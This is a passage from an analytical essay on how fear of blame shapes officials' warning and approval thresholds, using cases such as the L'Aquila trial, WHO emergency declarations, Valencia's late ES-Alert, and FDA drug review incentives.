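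Managers can judge analysts on how they reached a conclusion, such as whether they checked their sources and considered alternatives (process accountability), or on whether they were right (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each. Punishing people for outcomes they couldn't control is unfair, and may encourage them to stay with the consensus or to insist that a failed forecast was only "off on timing". Outcome accountability also gives people a reason to cheat. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by making more easy forecasts.

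Process accountability can turn into a ritual. Analysts may focus on persuading superiors that their methods are rigorous, and reviewers who share their assumptions may miss errors. Outcome accountability helps an analyst who disagrees with everyone else and turns out to be right, though only a long record can separate skill from luck. Tetlock and Mellers recommend trying combinations of the two, because nobody knows which would work best for intelligence agencies.

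### Managers who say they protect themselves

Some officials admit to choosing what is safest for them. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses a second-best one for self-protection. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half were defensive.

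Managers tended to report fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to mistakes by looking for causes instead of culprits (a correlation of −0.31). Managers who more readily raised problems with their superiors also tended to report fewer, but this correlation was weaker (−0.15). Together, all the factors measured, including age, experience and job satisfaction, explained only about 13% of the variation in how many defensive decisions managers reported.

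The managers' examples mostly concerned people they worked with. Of 298 usable examples, 35% involved avoiding a conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in a team to avoid a confrontation, and said some services had stalled for 16 months as a result. Managers under the direct influence of local politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the others. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that officials protect themselves because of the people they work with than because they fear the public.

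It also relies on self-report, and its design may have skewed the answers. The question began by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged them to report some. It then asked about decisions with a defensive "component", which could include many that were mostly sound. Managers received the invitation from their superiors, who may not have passed it on if they feared the answers. Artinger and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher because people underreport embarrassing behaviour, which is plausible, but managers with grievances may also have been more willing to reply. And a manager who has made many defensive decisions may find it comforting to say that the team punishes mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

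A later experiment by Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, is better evidence of cause. They gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a team in which it was unsafe to admit mistakes with a leader who lacked "authenticity" (roughly, openness and consistency). An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team, but made no further difference in a safe one. The researchers put the cost of missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, which they call a first estimate. The managers risked nothing by their choices, however, so the experiment may not show how they would behave with their jobs at stake.

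Neither study asked managers to estimate probabilities. Officials may knowingly choose the safer option and still have an accurate idea of what will happen.

### Cautious forecasters in Canada

The Canadian forecasts are better evidence about accuracy, because analysts made them as part of their work and had to defend them to their managers. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. The Brier score was 0.074, and the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock.

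The analysts were nonetheless underconfident, meaning their probabilities were closer to 50% than their record justified. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this by changing 90% to 100%, 75% to 90%, and so on, with matching changes below 50%. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency fell from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

An analyst who feared blame might be underconfident. The typical shortfall in confidence was 7.1 percentage points on questions that mattered more to policymakers and 4.4 on those that mattered less. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this could reflect either a professional norm of caution or analysts' awareness that they would have to defend their judgments to sceptical audiences. Either way, the judgments lost some accuracy. A question's importance is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but not to state a different one. Still,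 the difference between the more and less important questions was under three percentage points, which would rarely change a decision.

Analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, where Mandel and Barnes would have expected a cluster if analysts only wanted to avoid blame. This counts against the crudest hedging, but an analyst who says 75% instead of 90% is also leaving room for an excuse.

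Underconfidence may also be partly arithmetic. In *Policy Options*, Mandel remarked that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, while the analysts became more underconfident, with a typical shortfall of 10.6 points on harder questions against 4.4 on easier ones.

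Analysts who feared misses more than false alarms should overstate the chance of harmful events, not just move every number towards 50%. On average, the Canadian probabilities were within one percentage point of the overall frequency of events, so there was no general tendency to overpredict. But some of the forecasts concerned harmless events, such as who would win an election, and some said that an event would not happen. Mandel and Barnes did not score predictions of harm separately, so the average could hide a bias towards warning.

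*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. The forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. The forecasts were again accurate but underconfident, and easy topics did not explain the accuracy. The finding seems robust for this kind of work, although an independent team studying another agency would test it better.

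The prospect of blame may not explain why these analysts differed from the overconfident officials in Friedman's surveys. The officials gave quick, private answers to questions Friedman had chosen, while the Canadian analysts wrote about subjects they knew well, consulted other experts and had their work reviewed. Accountable analysts aren't always cautious. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and later improved.

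Training could also make analysts underconfident. Mandel and Tetlock say that analysts hear repeatedly about the dangers of overconfidence and almost nothing about underconfidence, and worry that the warnings replace one problem with the other. An analyst who took the training seriously could therefore become underconfident without fearing blame. To tell these explanations apart, an agency could ask analysts for a private estimate that no manager would see, before they write the one they have to defend. If the private estimates were just as cautious, the cause would more likely be training or temperament than fear of the people who read the reports.

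## What happened when warning services were blamed

If fear of blame moves the warning threshold, the threshold should fall after the public blames an agency for a miss and rise after an unpopular false alarm. The theory also predicts that in both cases officials will shift responsibility to others or make it harder to trace.

A threshold that moves in the expected direction isn't enough to show blame avoidance, because officials can also learn from a disaster. Suppose a flood service has assumed that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a flood shows that nineteen times is closer to the truth. The service should then lower its warning threshold from a 10% chance of flooding to 5%, even if nobody complains. To separate learning from blame avoidance, it helps to ask whether the disaster taught officials anything new about the harm, and whether colleagues elsewhere who saw the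 same disaster but had less to fear from critics changed their thresholds as much.

### L'Aquila and a quiet night in Tuscany

Small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for about three months in early 2009. On 31 March, the government's expert advisory commission on major risks met there to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, encouraged residents to stop worrying and raise a glass of wine, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013). Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people and forced about 65,000 of the city's 72,000 residents to leave their homes.

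In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the judge, Marco Billi, wrote 943 pages faulting the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Civil Protection, had ordered to calm the public. Billi did not fault them for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Reassurance is worse than silence because it may persuade people to stay indoors who would otherwise have slept outside.

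Appeal judges cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They acquitted him of manslaughter in 16 cases but not in 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The prosecutor complained that the ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and Civil Protection. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals in November 2015 and also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The blame therefore fell on the person who had reassured the public. But the scientists had spent two years under six-year sentences, and any effect on other experts should be clearest in that period.

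On the evening of 31 January 2013, after a week of small tremors, Civil Protection warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana, in Tuscany, that strong ones were possible. According to the local news site barganews (2013), the mayor received the warning at 21:00, tweeted at 22:19 that residents should sleep away from home, and then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes after the tweet, the mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or vulnerable buildings to leave. Thousands of people in the area were advised to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. By 07:30 the next morning, geophysicists had confirmed that there were no tremors overnight.

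In BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), Franco Gabrielli, the head of Civil Protection, calls alarmism about earthquakes the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that if the risk lay between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40 even if they thought it was closer to zero. She thought the cause was the prosecution, not the verdict. If she was right, the later acquittals would have done little to reverse the effect, because experts can't know in advance how a trial will end.

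This is a clear statement of the theory by people who dealt with the scientists every day, but they weren't neutral. One of Civil Protection's own officials had been convicted, and the department had a night of needless evacuations to explain, so blaming a court in another region was convenient. The department also stressed afterwards that the mayors had decided to evacuate.

The evacuations have other explanations. Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had a big impact, but thought something had also gone wrong in passing the scientists' assessment from one level of government to the next. The escalation began with a tweet, and phone apps that beep for tremors too small to feel had already made some residents anxious.

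The BBC article also calls the panic unprecedented in the area, which seems to be wrong. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) reports that in January 1985, 24 years before the L'Aquila earthquake, the geophysics institute warned live on the evening television news of possible strong tremors in the same valley. Residents left their homes, no earthquake came, and Civil Protection was accused of raising a false alarm.

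The evacuations probably do not reflect a better estimate of the harm on the scientists' part, because they learned little from L'Aquila about what earthquakes do. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six, told the appeal court that on 31 March 2009 he had shown a map with L'Aquila in the colour for the highest hazard. Garfagnana had also had a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in 1920. Mayors may have changed their estimates, because a mayor may never have thought hard about a strong earthquake until one killed 309 people.

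The evacuations also do not prove that anyone overwarned. If the tremors raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that night to one in 1,000, evacuating would make sense only if staying at home during an earthquake did more than 999 times the harm of a night in the car. That might well be true for residents of old stone houses. Nobody has published the probability the mayors had in mind, if they had one.

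There is better evidence that responsibility shifted away from experts and national officials. Gresta said that scientists had become more aware that their role was limited to their results and interpretations, and Civil Protection pointed to the mayors. It was still clear who was responsible, since a resident of Castelnuovo knew exactly who had told everyone to leave.

### Whether forecasters raise the odds for severe harm

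Maffini's remark about the 40% implies that experts state a higher probability than they believe when the potential harm is great. British psychologists and partners at four Southeast Asian weather agencies tested for a similar habit in 363 weather professionals, most of whom were not facing a trial.

The study used a chart like those many weather agencies use for warnings. Its columns show the severity of the impact in four steps from minimal to severe, and its rows show the likelihood in four steps from very low to high. Participants read about an impact of heavy rain and its probability, such as 10–30%, and clicked on the square for the warning they would issue. Because severity has its own columns, a forecaster doesn't need to raise the likelihood to show that an impact would be serious. If the two judgments are independent, a 20% chance of a severe flood belongs in the same row as a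 20% chance of a minor one.

In a pilot with 150 people, participants in the Philippines put more severe impacts in higher likelihood rows, but participants in Indonesia did not. In the main study, with 213 people, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but absent in Malaysia and the Philippines. In Vietnam, 79% of participants gave severe impacts a higher likelihood overall, compared with 61% in Indonesia, 52% in Malaysia and 47% in the Philippines. Experience with this kind of forecasting made no difference.

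The results for the Philippines reversed between the two studies, which is a reason for caution about any single country's results. The main study also had a problem there, because the recruitment email included the researchers' questions by mistake. Still, in all four countries, participants who rated an impact as more severe tended to rate it as more likely.

Few participants endorsed raising the likelihood when the impact was severe. When they had to choose between a chart that did this and one that kept the likelihood unchanged, 17% to 32% in each country chose the chart that raised it. How often people said they would raise the likelihood was unrelated to how often they had done so, and they may not have noticed they were doing it.

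The participants then acted as recipients and translated warnings on the chart into numerical probabilities. In Indonesia and Vietnam, they gave higher probabilities for severe impacts at every level of likelihood. They therefore inflated the likelihood when sending a warning and didn't correct for this when receiving one, so severity could raise a reader's estimate twice.

The forecasters showed this bias in an online survey about imaginary storms, where no answer could put their jobs at risk. They may have learned the habit at work, where a miss does have consequences, but they may also want people to act, or use "high" relative to how rare severe events are. Guarding against the more harmful error can be rational when a forecaster doesn't trust the probability. The researchers also note that the bias could reverse if a red warning would cause enough expense and disruption. So even if Italian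 scientists did start to quote the top of the range, the L'Aquila trial may only have strengthened a habit that forecasters elsewhere already have.

### Blame from both directions

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, faced opposite criticisms within five years. On 11 June 2009 it declared a pandemic of swine flu, which was caused by a new influenza virus. The declaration was based on how widely the virus had spread, not on how severe the illness was, and most cases were mild. Several governments bought far more vaccine than they used. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money, and critics pointed out that some of its advisers had links with drug companies. A review committee under the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised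 WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

It is debatable whether this was a false alarm, because the pandemic did happen. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the virus killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. The critics complained that the warning had led people to expect something much worse.

WHO was slow to declare an international emergency over Ebola in 2014. Health officials identified the virus in Guinea in March, and by June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was describing the epidemic as out of control. WHO declared the emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reported in 2015 that the delay had been significant and unjustifiable.

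The theory predicts this order, in which an agency is criticised for warning too readily and then waits too long. Margaret Chan was WHO's director-general both times. But the delay has good explanations that don't involve 2009. No earlier Ebola outbreak had killed more than a few hundred people, so officials had reason to expect the same of this one. WHO had also roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried in June 2014 about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. These officials feared blame from governments that a declaration would hurt, and that fear would have existed even if swine flu had never happened.

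WHO's later decisions don't settle whether blame for its late Ebola declaration in 2014 made it quicker to declare emergencies. In February 2016 it declared an emergency over the Zika virus while scientists were still investigating whether the virus caused birth defects, which suggests a lower threshold. But when Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's emergency committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 without recommending a declaration, and WHO declared an emergency only in July 2019. If WHO had mainly wanted to avoid another late declaration, it would probably have acted sooner. Some of the change since 2014 also came from learning, since the West African epidemic showed that Ebola could spread through large cities. In 2016 WHO also put its emergency work into a single programme under one head, which made responsibility easier to trace.

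American intelligence agencies are the usual example of accountability ping-pong. In October 2002, just over a year after missing the September 2001 attacks, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all of these judgments had been wrong. The order of events doesn't show that the first failure caused the second, because analysts had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had good reason to correct for that. The agencies' 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work could likewise reflect either caution after Iraq or new intelligence. Congress did shift responsibility in 2004, when it put a new director of national intelligence above the existing agencies. Blame may also affect those who receive warnings differently from those who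 issue them. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that a policymaker who acts on a false warning faces visible consequences, whereas the consequences of ignoring a correct one are spread among predecessors and colleagues. If so, politicians may still delay acting even when analysts warn more readily.

### Valencia and the late phone alert

Since February 2023, Spain's regional governments have been able to send an emergency message to every mobile phone in an area through the ES-Alert system. On 3 September 2023, everyone in the Madrid region received one about an approaching storm. The storm went on to kill eight people, but the message drew angry complaints. According to El País' *Los mensajes de alerta se multiplican por cinco después de la dana* (2026), Juanma Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said a public body that warns of extreme danger must be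 very sure, because the warning has social and economic consequences. Officials in other regions could see that they risked criticism if they sent a message.

On 29 October 2024 torrential rain flooded towns around Valencia and killed 233 people. Aemet, the national weather service, had raised its warning to red that morning. The phone alert went out at 20:11, after the Poyo ravine had overflowed. Valencia had tested the phone alert system, ES-Alert, but never used it in an emergency. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that the judge investigating the deaths later obtained a draft of the alert that ordered people to stay indoors. The final message only recommended that they avoid travelling.

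The testimony suggests that Valencian officials delayed mostly for reasons other than the complaints in Madrid. Jorge Suárez, an emergency official, told the judge that he had drafted a message by 17:45. In *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*, Rallo (2025) reports that Suárez blamed the delay on doubts about the wording, a videoconference with mayors, and corrections to words and accents in Spanish and Valencian. He also said that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, opposed sending the message without the mayors' knowledge. Consulting the mayors could have been a way to share responsibility, or a courtesy to the people who would have to act. Suárez was involved in the events himself, so his account may be partly self-protective.

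By October 2026 the judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, had collected 690 statements, and Onda Cero's *Macrocausa de la DANA* (2026) reports that her investigation will run until at least 30 April 2027. Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, are the only suspects. In March 2026 the regional high court refused to open a case against Carlos Mazón, the region's former president, because it did not consider him legally responsible for managing the emergency.

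Officials have also disputed who was responsible. The Interior Ministry told the judge that ES-Alert was a regional responsibility, according to Infobae's *Interior señala a la jueza de la dana que el sistema ES-Alert*. The regional government and the river authority have given conflicting accounts of the day. These are the kind of reactive steps Hinterleitner and Sager describe, although the ministry's claim about ES-Alert is accurate.

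Alerts then became much more common across Spain. El País obtained the Interior Ministry's counts up to 5 February 2026, and Europa Press's *Un experto aboga por "afinar" el Es-Alert* (2026) gives a total of 534 by mid-September.

| Period | Alerts sent in Spain | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2023 to the flood | 45 | 2 |
| The flood to 5 February 2026 | 214 | 14 |
| 5 February to mid-September 2026 | 275 | 37 |

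Caballero and Galán (2026) write in *Un país en alerta* that alerts have increased tenfold since the flood. They count 47 from 1 to 19 October 2026, all for rain, more than the whole country sent in the twenty months before the flood.

These figures show that officials use the system more, but they don't establish that officials have lowered their threshold. Phone alerts were new in 2023 and would probably have spread anyway. Weather also affects the totals, and half of Andalusia's 21 alerts up to early February came in one very wet January. Wildfires are now the most common reason for an alert, and telling people to leave the path of a fire that is already burning involves little forecasting. The ministry's figures also don't show how many alerts were followed by harm, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from them.

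The increase also wasn't concentrated in Valencia, the region that took the blame, which sent 26 of the 214 alerts in the fifteen months after the flood. Catalonia has sent far more than any other region. Diari Catalunya's *Civil Protection activates ES-Alert five times in January* (2026) reports that Catalonia's total rose from 36 in 2024 to 75 in 2025, though only 59 of the 75 were for real dangers. Catalan officials may have feared being blamed as Mazón was, or they may have drawn a sensible lesson from Valencia's flood.

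Valencia now sends its messages much earlier, which is the best evidence of a lower threshold. Levante-EMV's *Un total de 20 Es-Alert desde el «tardío y erróneo» del 29-O* (2026) counts 20 weather alerts from the day of the flood to mid-February 2026. The region sent nine in the first fifteen days or so, when the streets were still under water, and then none for almost five months. After that, it usually sent one soon after Aemet issued a red warning, even when the warning was for the following day. On 28 September 2025, the message went out almost 13 hours before the warning period began. On 28 December, it went out 38 minutes after Aemet's announcement. On the day of the flood, it had gone out more than 12 hours after the red warning.

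Valencian officials sent two more alerts on 17 October 2026, the day before torrential rain was forecast to fall (Arnal Tárrega, *La dana Adam lleva a la Generalitat a enviar dos ES-Alert*, 2026). Rosa Álvarez, who leads an association of victims' families, attributes the change to better coordination, because "nobody wants to do a Mazón", and doesn't credit the officials with having learned anything (Europa Press, *Asociaciones víctimas dana ante ES-Alert en nuevas dana*, 2026).

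She may be right about the motive, but a service that cared only about preventing harm would also send alerts earlier after the flood. Before it, officials might reasonably have wondered whether a phone message would save anyone. Ruiz Tobarra believes that most of the deaths were avoidable and blames the late, mistaken message. If so, the flood showed that a timely alert can save many lives and that the old threshold was much too high. But the high court questioned whether there was a causal link between the alert and the deaths, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026). The two courts are arguing about criminal liability, but to set a threshold, officials also need to know how many people an earlier message would have saved.

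Signs of defensiveness are easier to find in when officials send alerts. A red warning from Aemet gives them a document to cite, so sending an alert within minutes of it protects them in the way Hood expects a protocol to. It also gives residents more time. Self-protection and concern for residents would lead to different decisions when the danger is high but Aemet hasn't issued a red warning, or when a red warning covers an area where few people are at risk. In February 2026, Valencia sent its first alert for wind to phones throughout the region, with a different message for the provinces outside Castellón. Levante-EMV mentions a red warning only for Castellón, one of the region's three provinces. Gusts there reached 172 kilometres per hour, so an alert was reasonable, but the newspaper gives no comparable reason for waking people in the other two.

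Lower thresholds haven't prevented late alerts. On 16 September 2026, heavy rain fell on some of the same towns, and the alert arrived at 22:08. A victims' association said the roads and garages had already flooded. La Voz de Galicia's *Valencia y Cataluña reviven el miedo a la dana* (2026) reports the reply of the new regional president, Juanfran Pérez Llorca, that all the plans and warnings had worked perfectly and that the emergency coordination centre had followed technical criteria. He denied the problem and pointed to experts, two years after a disaster that should have made Valencian officials wary of sending alerts late.

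An early alert can also create blame for a past failure. Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025) reports that when Valencia sent its message well ahead of the storm in September 2025, Ruiz Tobarra asked for a report on it so that she could compare it with the late one. Officials who warn early show what was possible, and a later official who waits will be compared with them. That could keep thresholds for warning low long after the public has forgotten the flood.

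Urbano Fra Paleo, a specialist in disaster risk, told El País that politicians will have to answer for failing to send an alert before a disaster and for sending one when the danger doesn't arrive. He wants protocols for alerts but doesn't think officials are overreacting. In 2026, Spain approved new guidelines that list the hazards for which regions may send alerts, but regional authorities still decide whether to send one.

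### What too many warnings cost

Héctor Esteban, who heads the telecommunications engineering school at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, worries that repeated alerts will make people stop noticing them. He would still rather send a false alarm than fail to warn people of a real disaster. Whether that is wise depends on how much each false alarm reduces the attention people pay to later alerts.

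The best-known estimate comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, in which the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local warnings that no tornado followed. Holding other things constant, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and injuries 14% to 32% higher, where this false alarm share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places.

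Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally, so the weather service could not reduce deaths by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If that estimate is right, the American forecasters who raised their warning threshold after 2011 did little to help the public, and lowering it again might also do little.

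The estimate compares places, though, and doesn't track how individuals respond to sirens. A region with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, or people who respond differently for other reasons, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. Experiments provide more direct evidence. PreventionWeb's *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* describes one at the University of Washington in which false alarms made participants less willing to take precautions.

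Later surveys of people who live with tornado warnings cast doubt on the effect. JooYoung Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that how often people thought warnings were false was unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate didn't predict whether they reported taking shelter either. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, but these were people who hear real warnings. If residents don't know the false alarm rate, it is hard to see how it could change their response.

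The disagreement matters less for Valencia than for Catalonia. Valencia sent about 11 weather alerts in the fifteen months after the immediate aftermath of the flood, while Catalans received several in one week of January 2026, though not all in the same place. Catalan officials are developing a less harsh sound for milder warnings, and Esteban would reserve the loudest category for immediate danger. In the University of Washington experiment, warnings worked best when they included a probability, which suggests another remedy. A household that is told of a 30% chance and stays dry has less reason to think the forecasters were wrong.

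## Drug regulators and the blame for approving or refusing

In his 1986 article, Kent Weaver remarked that people often accused the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, of being too restrictive out of fear of another thalidomide. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The FDA did not approve it at the time because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe.

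For a drug regulator, refusing a product is like issuing a warning. The regulator misses when it approves a drug that does more harm than good, and raises a false alarm when it refuses or delays one that would have done more good than harm. Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide was a hit, and an unusually visible one, because Americans could see the birth defects the drug had caused in other countries.

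President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, cites a commentary according to which her colleagues learned from this that nobody at the FDA would get credit for saving lives by acting quickly. If that is right, officials had reason to be cautious both because they feared another thalidomide and because they had seen that caution could bring praise and power.

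### Victims with names and victims without

Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalled a supervisor who agreed that the evidence for a drug was compelling but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The story, which rests on Miller's recollection alone, appears in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency. Miller contrasts it with the swine flu vaccine of 1976, which temporarily paralysed a small number of people. Reporters, the public and Congress attacked the officials who had allowed it.

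Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a new drug would save one in ten of them. If the review takes six months longer than necessary, the drug would have saved about 500 of the 5,000 people who die in that time. Nobody can tell which 500. Each family knows at most that the drug had a 10% chance of saving their relative, and most have never heard of it. If the FDA approves the drug promptly and it paralyses 50 people, each of them can point to a prescription and the date the symptoms began. Prompt approval would save ten lives for every person paralysed, but only the people paralysed would know that they could blame the FDA's decision.

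Drug injuries are easier to trace when they rarely happen without the drug. Malformations like those thalidomide caused are otherwise very rare, so doctors could connect them to the drug. If a painkiller raises the risk of a heart attack by a third, about three in four heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and no patient can tell whether the drug caused theirs. A regulator who fears blame should therefore worry most about side effects that are otherwise rare, even when a common one hurts more people.

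The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. The question is fair, but it assumes that officials could have known yesterday what they know today. Some of the delay is needed to gather evidence that the drug works.

Whether the FDA was too cautious is disputed. From the 1970s, economists and drug companies complained of a "drug lag" behind Europe. Davis and Abraham (2013), in *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, review the evidence and find little support for the complaint. In one study of 34 important drugs, the FDA ranked third of eight countries for speed. In 1980, congressional auditors looked at 27 applications that had waited more than three years and found that the companies had submitted incomplete evidence. Abraham had earlier examined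 five anti-inflammatory drugs that the FDA approved in the 1970s and 1980s. None was a significant advance on existing drugs, and safety problems later forced three off the market. Five drugs of one type are too few to settle the matter, and Davis and Abraham are as critical of the industry as the think tanks are of the FDA.

A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive described two camps, one saying that the FDA approved drugs too readily and the other that it rejected them too readily, with no obvious way to decide between them. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported both complaints again.

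### A reputation with several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the FDA's main concern is its reputation. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Prying the lid off the FDA*, 2002) that the agency is slow because "it doesn't want to make visible mistakes", which sounds like blame avoidance. But he is more interested in what a good reputation lets the agency do. Doctors who trust its approvals will prescribe new drugs, politicians who trust it will give it more freedom, and good scientists will want to work there. Patients waiting for a treatment are another audience, and they care about speed.

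*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models this idea. Each drug harms people at some underlying rate, which the regulator estimates from trial results. Chance affects those results, so the estimate improves as the regulator waits for more evidence. Withdrawing an approved drug damages the reputation the agency is trying to protect. A sensible regulator therefore considers what it could learn by waiting, and doesn't approve a drug as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

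Suppose, to simplify, that an agency gains 10 points of reputation by approving a safe drug and loses 60 by approving a dangerous one, and that officials see a 10% chance that this drug is dangerous. Approving it today is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60), or 3 points on average. Another trial would settle the question, and the agency could then approve the drug only if it was safe, which is worth 9 points on average minus the reputation lost through the delay. If the patients are scattered and the agency would lose 2 points by delaying, waiting is worth 7, so it waits. If the patients are organised and it would lose 7 points, waiting is worth only 2, so it approves the same drug today on the same evidence.

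Carpenter's data fit this account in part. In a 2002 study, he found that the FDA tended to approve drugs faster when the disease put people in hospital for longer. It also approved arthritis drugs faster than asthma drugs, although asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. He attributes this to politics, since people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and better organised. That comparison involves only two diseases, and asthma drugs may have been harder to assess. The hospital finding doesn't support one theory over another, because an agency that cared only about public health would also review drugs for serious diseases first.

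In Carpenter's model, a neutral regulator would approve large companies' drugs faster, because it has seen more of their products and is less uncertain about them. This holds even for a company whose safety record is worse than average. Critics can therefore easily misread an agency's motives. Large companies do get faster approvals, and many scholars have taken this as evidence that industry controls the regulator.

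### Deciding so that nobody complains

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver imagines an official who regulates an electricity company's prices and wants both to serve the public and to look competent. The official should review the prices if the company's costs have fallen and leave the company alone if they have risen. The company knows its costs, but the official has only imperfect evidence of them. Some officials judge this evidence better than others, and outsiders such as future employers don't know which ones.

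A company can exploit an official's concern for her reputation by publicising her mistakes only when she is tough. Suppose half of officials are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half do so 60% of the time. If all officials follow the evidence, outsiders who see a tough decision proved right will put the chance that the official is able at 60%. If it is proved wrong, they will put it at 20%. They learn nothing from a generous decision, so their estimate stays at 50%. A less able official who is tough can expect an average estimate of (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 20%), or 44%, so she will look better if she is generous. An able official who is tough can expect 56%, so she has no reason to avoid tough decisions.

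The result is too much generosity, even without bribery. The bias is self-limiting, because if less able officials were always generous, toughness would prove ability and they would want to be tough again. In Leaver's model, less able officials ignore their evidence some of the time, and they do so more often the more they care about their reputations.

Leaver tested this on 99 electric utilities in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. Commissioners with short terms have to think sooner about their next job, so Leaver expected them to avoid price reviews when costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners, long terms would be worse, because they allow time for a corrupt relationship to develop. The results fit Leaver's account better. Lengthening a term from five to six years was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and about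 12 points where costs had fallen most. An extra year was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household.

This evidence is indirect. The records don't consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review. Only five states changed their terms in the period, so most of the comparison is between different states. Commissioners with long terms may also be braver for reasons unrelated to their next job, such as independence from the governor. But the result gives some support to McGraw and colleagues' suggestion that counter-terrorism officials should have long or fixed terms.

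Leaver did not study drugs, but her reasoning suggests that the bias in drug regulation would run the other way. A price review exposes a tough official's mistakes because the company's costs come out at the hearing. In drug regulation, mistakes are exposed by approval, since thousands of people then start taking the product. A refused drug usually stays off the market, so nobody finds out whether the refusal was right. A reviewer who doubts her own judgment can avoid exposure by asking for another study.

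In the model, the bias disappears if outsiders learn about both kinds of mistake, because a weak official can then no longer hide a mistake. Organised patients can't quite achieve this, because they can make a refusal as controversial as an approval but can't know whether the drug they want works.

### When waiting became the scandal

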